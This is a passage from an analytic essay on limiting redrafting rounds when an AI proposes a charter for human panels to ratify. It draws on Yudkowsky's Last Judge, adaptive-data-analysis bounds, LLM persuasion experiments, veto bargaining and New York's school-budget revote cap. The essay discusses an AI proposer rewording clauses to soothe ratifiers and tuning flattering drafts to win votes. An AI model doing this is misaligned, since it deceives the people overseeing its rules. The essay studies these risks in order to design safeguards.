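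Somebody also has to decide which groups count. Dividing users by religion protects different people than dividing them by country or age does, and a small minority inside a large group can still lose every vote. Each added group is also one more that can reject the charter. The proportional veto that Chooi and colleagues recommend works without named groups, but it requires people's preferences over many drafts instead of a single vote. Any named groups should be chosen before drafting begins, preferably by someone other than the developer, because a proposer who already knows how people voted could draw the boundaries so that every group approves.

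## Limiting the number of redrafting rounds

A developer whose charter fails its vote will usually want to write another. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) considered how often to allow retries in a much more ambitious case, an AI that works out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and then acts on the answer. Before letting it act, the programmers might appoint a Last Judge, someone known for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to look at the outcome. The Judge could approve or reject the outcome but could not ask for changes.

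If a design was rejected, the programmers could change it and try again. Yudkowsky thought they should get "at least three tries", which he counted as 1.6 bits of influence over the future. But he thought they should be extremely reluctant to look through sixteen solutions for a good one, and he considered it gerrymandering to search among acceptable outcomes for the one that suited them best. In his view, a failed first try meant that they had asked too little of themselves and should rethink their whole strategy. He allowed that going past three tries might still be better than letting humanity perish.

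### What three tries amount to

The 1.6 bits is log₂ 3, and sixteen solutions take 4 bits. These figures cover only the votes. If a panel has already chosen each charter as its favourite of 16 drafts before the vote, three votes bring the total to 5.6 bits, the same as choosing one draft from 48.

A cap on votes can leave the developer without a charter. If ratifiers would accept one in ten independent drafts, a cap of three votes produces a charter only 27% of the time.

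| Chance that ratifiers accept a given draft | 1 try | 3 tries | 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 81% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | over 99.9% |

To have a 90% chance of success within three tries, a developer needs drafts that ratifiers would accept 54% of the time. A strict cap therefore pushes developers to do the work before the first vote, as Yudkowsky wanted.

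If the tries are independent, however, the cap doesn't improve the charters that pass. As with the first-acceptable-draft rule, the winner is a random draw from the acceptable drafts, whether it passes on the first vote or the sixteenth. If one acceptable draft in 100 is seductive, 1% of ratified charters will be seductive under any cap.

One reason to cap redrafting rounds is that votes are partly luck. With 100 ratifiers and a 55% threshold, a charter with true approval of 50% passes 18% of the time. If a developer puts three such charters to three new panels, the chance that at least one passes is 45%, and with sixteen it is 96%. Panels of 1,000 nearly eliminate this problem, reducing the chance for three tries to below 0.3%. The stronger reason for a cap is that the proposer learns from each refusal, so real redrafts are not independent.

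### How much a refusal teaches

Suppose ratifiers reject a charter and write that the clause on withholding information alarmed them. The proposer can change what the assistant does or reword the clause until it no longer alarms anyone. Either may win the next vote, but rewording is easier.

A similar problem arises in adaptive data analysis, where researchers use the result of one test to choose what to test next on the same data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proved that k bits of feedback multiply the chance of a misleading result by at most 2^k. With k bits, the proposer can receive at most 2^k different messages, so it might write at most 2^k different drafts in response. If each of those drafts has a chance β of misleading the panel, the chance that the draft it writes misleads the panel is at most 2^k × β.

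When a panel of 1,000 people votes on a draft written without knowledge of the panel, the chance that the vote overstates true approval by five points or more is at most 0.67%, by Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose the proposer may submit up to three drafts, the panel answers only yes or no, and a yes ends the process. The proposer then learns nothing before the third draft except that the first two were rejected, and so could in principle have written all three before the first vote. The chance that any of the three votes overstates approval by that much is at most 3 × 0.67%, or about 2%. Refusing without giving reasons therefore keeps the selection pressure from redrafting close to Yudkowsky's 1.6 bits.

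Richer replies allow many more possible drafts. A score from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, or 6.7 bits, so two scores can lead to 101² different third drafts. English prose carries very roughly one bit per letter, so a 200-word comment carries about 1,000 bits. The table shows how large the panel must be to keep the total risk at 2%.

| Reply after each refusal | Bits added to the refusal | Possible third drafts | Panel size needed |
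|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Main objection, from a list of eight | 3 | 64 | 1,640 |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 6.7 | 10,201 | 2,630 |
| 200 words of comments | about 1,000 | about 2²⁰⁰⁰ | 278,000 |

These are worst cases, because no proposer could exploit every letter of a comment. A developer can avoid the problem by drawing 1,000 new ratifiers for each vote. The proposer then knows nothing about the new panel's chance errors, so Russo and Zou's bound on the overstatement is zero, and the total risk stays at 2% whatever the earlier panels wrote.

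New ratifiers still share the old ones' tastes, and the counting argument applies to tastes too. Suppose a charter's appeal depends on ten either-or choices of wording, and the proposer doesn't know which options people prefer. There are 1,024 combinations, so a proposer who gets three attempts, and is told only that each failed draft was refused, will find the most appealing combination at most 0.3% of the time. Written comments could reveal all ten preferences after a single vote. But a model trained on millions of human ratings may already be able to predict those preferences, in which case keeping replies short gives no protection.

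### Reusing a panel safely

Dwork and colleagues showed that reusing a holdout, meaning data set aside for checking results, can make a useless rule look accurate. They generated 20,000 records with 10,000 random features each, labeled every record by coin toss, and set half the records aside as the holdout. Their simulated analyst kept features that seemed to predict the label in both halves, then combined the 500 that looked strongest in the first half. The combination was right more than 63% of the time on the holdout, although no rule could be expected to beat 50% on new records. A developer would repeat this mistake by testing thousands of phrases on a panel, building a charter from the ones that did well, and asking the same panel to approve it.

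Their remedy, the reusable holdout, places a program called Thresholdout between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst works freely with the other half of the data, the training set, and submits each result for checking. If the result is about the same on both sets (within about four percentage points in the experiment), the program returns the training figure, so the analyst learns only that the result holds up. Otherwise it returns the holdout figure with random noise added and counts that answer against a fixed limit. Once the limit is reached, the program stops answering. With Thresholdout, the false 63% no longer appeared, and when the researchers planted 20 features that really did predict the label, the analyst still found a good rule.

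Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a simpler method for machine learning contests, in which teams repeatedly submit predictions to be scored on hidden data. The Ladder shows a team its new score only if it clearly beats the team's previous best, and otherwise repeats the old score. This blocks an attack in which a team submits random guesses, keeps those that score above half, and combines them by majority vote. If every score is shown, going from 10 guesses to 1,000 makes the false gain about ten times as large, while the Ladder's limit on error grows by a factor of less than 1.5 because each new best score makes the next one harder to reach.

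An outside body could run a Ladder for charters. Suppose it keeps a reserve panel of 1,000 people, and a fifth of them change their verdict between two drafts. Blum and Hardt's automatic version would then report a new score only if approval rose by about 1.4 points or more. If approval rose from 48% to 49%, the proposer would still see 48%, but a rise to 53% would be reported as 53%. Each team should have only one record. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so if a developer enters drafts under five names, the panel must be about five times as large.

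In practice, people can reuse test data heavily without much harm. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a Kaggle contest to predict the quality of photographs. The leading entries scored slightly worse on the 3,600 photographs used for the public rankings than on the 8,400 Kaggle held back, the opposite of what overfitting would produce. The Ladder gave almost the same rankings as full scores. Blum and Hardt suggest that contestants who only check whether a new entry clearly beats their last one are following the Ladder without knowing it.

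This is a good reason not to impose elaborate safeguards on an honest developer who has a large panel. But the contest averaged only about nine submissions per team, and smaller test sets fare worse, as Hu and Tang found with 16 reused questions. People, unlike photographs, also get tired. Someone reading a third charter remembers the first two and may approve it just to be finished. These methods also correct only for luck, so if a flattering draft pleases the whole population, Thresholdout will correctly confirm its approval score.

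### Persuasion over three rounds

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) compared one round of persuasion with three, using 475 test cases from four collections of debates and arguments. One language model argued for a claim, and another, playing the listener, gave its position on a seven-point scale. With DeepSeek-R1 as persuader and a small Llama model as listener, the listener's position shifted by an average of 0.23 points after one round and 1.27 after three. The difference was smaller with other listeners.

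| Listener | Shift after one round | Shift after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.48 | 1.81 |

Three rounds achieved more than five times as much as one round with Llama, but only about 1.2 times as much with Mistral. The most persuadable listener had already changed its position a lot after a single message.

The listener also read three messages instead of one, so the experiment does not separate the effect of learning from that of repetition. Stronger persuaders varied their messages more from round to round, which suggests that they were adapting. To check the simulation, 45 people reviewed 149 transcripts, and their ratings indicated that the Llama listener changed its position in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts, but people might not move as far. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, a conversation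 with GPT-4o moved people only about 1.4 times as far as a single message, a ratio closer to Mistral's than to Llama's.

A redrafted charter also replaces the previous draft instead of adding another argument to it. The result is most relevant when the proposer sends each new draft to the same ratifiers with a reply to their objections, because the ratifiers are then in a conversation with a persuader. New ratifiers who see only the latest draft read a single message, though the proposer has had more practice writing it.

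### What criticism repairs

The best argument for many rounds is that critics find real faults. Participants in the Habermas Machine study preferred statements revised after one round of critique. A rejection without reasons could lead the proposer to rewrite a popular clause and miss a contradiction elsewhere.

Yudkowsky's objection to steering also applies less directly here. He feared that a few programmers would choose the future for everyone, whereas ratifiers who ask for changes are shaping rules for an assistant they will use themselves. Few people call it gerrymandering when legislatures amend a bill many times, but legislators can write the amendments. In propose-and-ratify, the AI decides how to respond to each comment, so ratifiers can ask for a change and get a more soothing description of the old rule.

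Each further round of redrafting probably helps less than the one before. Suppose a first draft has eight serious faults and each round of comments uncovers half of those that remain. The first four rounds then repair 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 faults. If what the proposer learns about readers' tastes in each round does as much harm as 0.75 of a fault, the fourth round is the first to make the charter worse. Nobody has measured the benefit or the harm of a round for charters, and learning about tastes also slows down, so the right stopping point could be earlier or much later.

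A developer can have many of a draft's faults repaired without teaching the proposer how to win the vote. Before ratification begins, critics who will not vote could comment on the draft as often as they like. An independent editor would tell the proposer about faults, such as conflicting clauses, but withhold praise and reactions to the tone. The editor would gain some power over the result and would sometimes withhold a fair complaint, since a condescending tone can be a real fault. Once voting starts, ratifiers could choose their main objection from a published list of eight, so the proposer would know where to look but learn at most 3 extra bits of information from each refusal.

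### Bargaining with voters who can only refuse

So far the proposer has only wanted approval, but a developer may also prefer some charters to others. Political scientists and economists have studied how far such a proposer can push voters toward the outcome it prefers. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) builds on a 1978 model by Romer and Rosenthal, in which an agenda setter makes a single proposal and the voter can only accept it or keep the status quo.

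Suppose charters differ only in how freely they let the assistant withhold information, on a scale where the current charter is at 0 and the developer's favourite is at 1. The median voter wants 0.3 and accepts any charter at least as close to 0.3 as the current one. A developer who knows this proposes 0.6, or slightly less. The proposal passes, and the median voter is hardly better off than before. A majority would have preferred 0.3, but the developer never put it to a vote.

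Ali and colleagues model a proposer, here the developer, who can try again after each refusal but doesn't know exactly what the voter wants. Suppose the median voter wants either 0.4 or 0.7. A proposal of 0.8 passes in both cases. A developer who hopes for more might start at 1 and come down after a refusal. But a patient voter at 0.7 will expect 0.8 to follow and refuse 1, so the developer gains almost nothing by starting high. The researchers call this pattern skimming, and under it repeated offers protect voters.

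In the opposite pattern, leapfrogging, the developer starts low, proposing slightly less than 0.4, which a voter at 0.4 accepts. A refusal shows that the voter is at 0.7, so the developer then proposes 1 and has no reason to lower the offer. The voter accepts because 1 is better than 0. If the developer thinks there is a 75% chance that the voter is at 0.7, leapfrogging raises the average result from 0.80 to 0.85. A voter at 0.7 ends up with 1 instead of 0.8.

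Either pattern can be stable, depending on what the two sides expect of each other, so the theory does not show that a cap always helps voters. Without a cap, voters can sometimes hold out because they know the developer will keep making concessions. A cap lets the developer credibly present the last proposal as final and so regain much of its power as agenda setter.

The theory supports short replies more clearly. Ali and colleagues extend their results to a committee that decides by majority, provided the proposer sees only whether each offer passed. A vote count would also show how close each offer came to passing. An outside body could therefore keep the vote totals sealed until the process ends, then publish them all so anyone can check the results.

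### New York's two-vote limit

New York's education law already sets such a cap for many school districts, which may not put a budget to voters more than twice for any school year. If voters reject the first budget, the school board may resubmit it, submit a revised one or skip the second vote. After a second defeat, the board must adopt a final budget itself. According to *School Finance* (2022), from the state teachers' union NYSUT, this contingency budget may not raise the district's total property tax above the previous year's.

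Boards rarely reach that point. In 2022, voters approved 668 budgets and rejected seven. In another year, 96% of districts won their first vote and 24 went on to a second, according to Empire Center's *two dozen school districts are returning to the polls for budget revotes*. Newsday's *Three Village school officials approve $220M contingency budget* (2021) describes a Long Island district that lost both votes and had to freeze its property taxes for a year. Only one other district in the state had to do the same.

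So a cap of two can work for years without causing frequent deadlock. These figures do not show that the cap improves budgets, because they include no comparison with places that allow more votes. Each school budget also resembles the previous year's, so boards have a good idea of what will pass, whereas the developer of a first charter would not.

Under the law, a board may resubmit a rejected budget unchanged, so the second vote can be just another chance at a better turnout. A charter procedure could instead require the proposer to publish what it changed and why, which comes closer to Yudkowsky's full rethink. The law's limit resets each school year. Without a similar waiting period in a charter, a developer could use up three votes, rename the project and begin again the next day.

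### After the last refusal

The outcome of a final refusal decides how much pressure the last vote puts on ratifiers. In the agenda-setter model, a voter who wants v, and who will get s after a refusal, accepts proposals up to 2v − s. For the voter at 0.3, the limits are:

| Fallback after a refusal | Highest proposal the voter accepts |
|---|---|
| 0.3, the voter's own favourite | 0.3 |
| 0, the current charter | 0.6 |
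| −0.4, much stricter than the current charter | 1.0 |

Under the worst of these fallbacks, the voter has good reason to approve even the developer's favourite proposal. For example, a developer who threatens to withdraw a product that people depend on could win approval for almost any charter. Letting the developer choose alone after the last refusal is just as bad, because a developer who expects to lose can wait and then adopt its favourite anyway.

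Spotlight News quotes New York State Assembly member George Amedore's objection that boards could threaten taxpayers with huge tax increases if voters rejected the initial budget. Freezing taxes after a rejection removes that threat. It also gives boards a reason to propose a budget voters will accept, since a rejection leaves them with less money than they asked for.

Keeping the current charter is often a reasonable fallback, as long as the developer does not secretly prefer it. A new assistant has no current charter, so before drafting begins, a separate group could approve a short, plain one that would apply for a fixed period if every proposal fails. This charter should be acceptable to ratifiers but restrictive enough that the developer wants to replace it. For instance, it could limit the assistant to a narrow range of tasks.

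Even a good fallback fails if the developer refuses to accept it. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers a Judge that software derives from a real person. If that judge kept refusing approval, a sensible team might decide it was malfunctioning and switch it off, especially if they feared a rival was about to launch something worse. The essay also warns that the judge's approval proves little when the judge and the designers share a mistaken assumption.

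Yudkowsky's exception for saving humanity would permit the same override, and a company losing customers to a competitor may convince itself that its case is nearly as urgent. The fallback should therefore take effect automatically after the last refusal, and someone other than the developer should control it. A developer who wanted a fourth vote would then have to ask for it in public.
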